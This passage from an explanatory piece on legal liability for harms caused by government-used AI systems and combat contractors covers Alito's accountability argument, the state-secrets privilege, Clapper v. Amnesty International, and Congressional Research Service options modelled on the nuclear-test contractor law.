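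Alito's argument is strongest when the complaint is about a decision to use force, because voters can remove a president who starts a reckless war but not a jury that second-guesses that decision. It is weaker when the complaint is about a defect in a commercial model, because the developer is unelected and Congress has not required agencies to explain a model's part in an accident. Judges can already use the state-secrets privilege to address his valid concern about sensitive evidence.

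The critics are right that the exclusions leave agencies with little outside scrutiny, but lawsuits against companies would only partly correct this. Such lawsuits work best after an accident in which the system failed in a way the government had not authorised and the victims can be identified. Someone whom an intelligence service wrongly flags may never find out. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the people bringing it could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages.

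The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could bar suits against combat contractors altogether, bar them only where the contractor followed specific commands, or leave the matter to the courts. It cites the law on contractors that carried out nuclear weapons tests as a precedent for a complete bar. Under that law, people who blamed fallout for their cancers had to sue the government instead, and the government defeated their claims by showing that its decisions about the tests were discretionary. Many of them received money only after Congress created a compensation fund in 1990.
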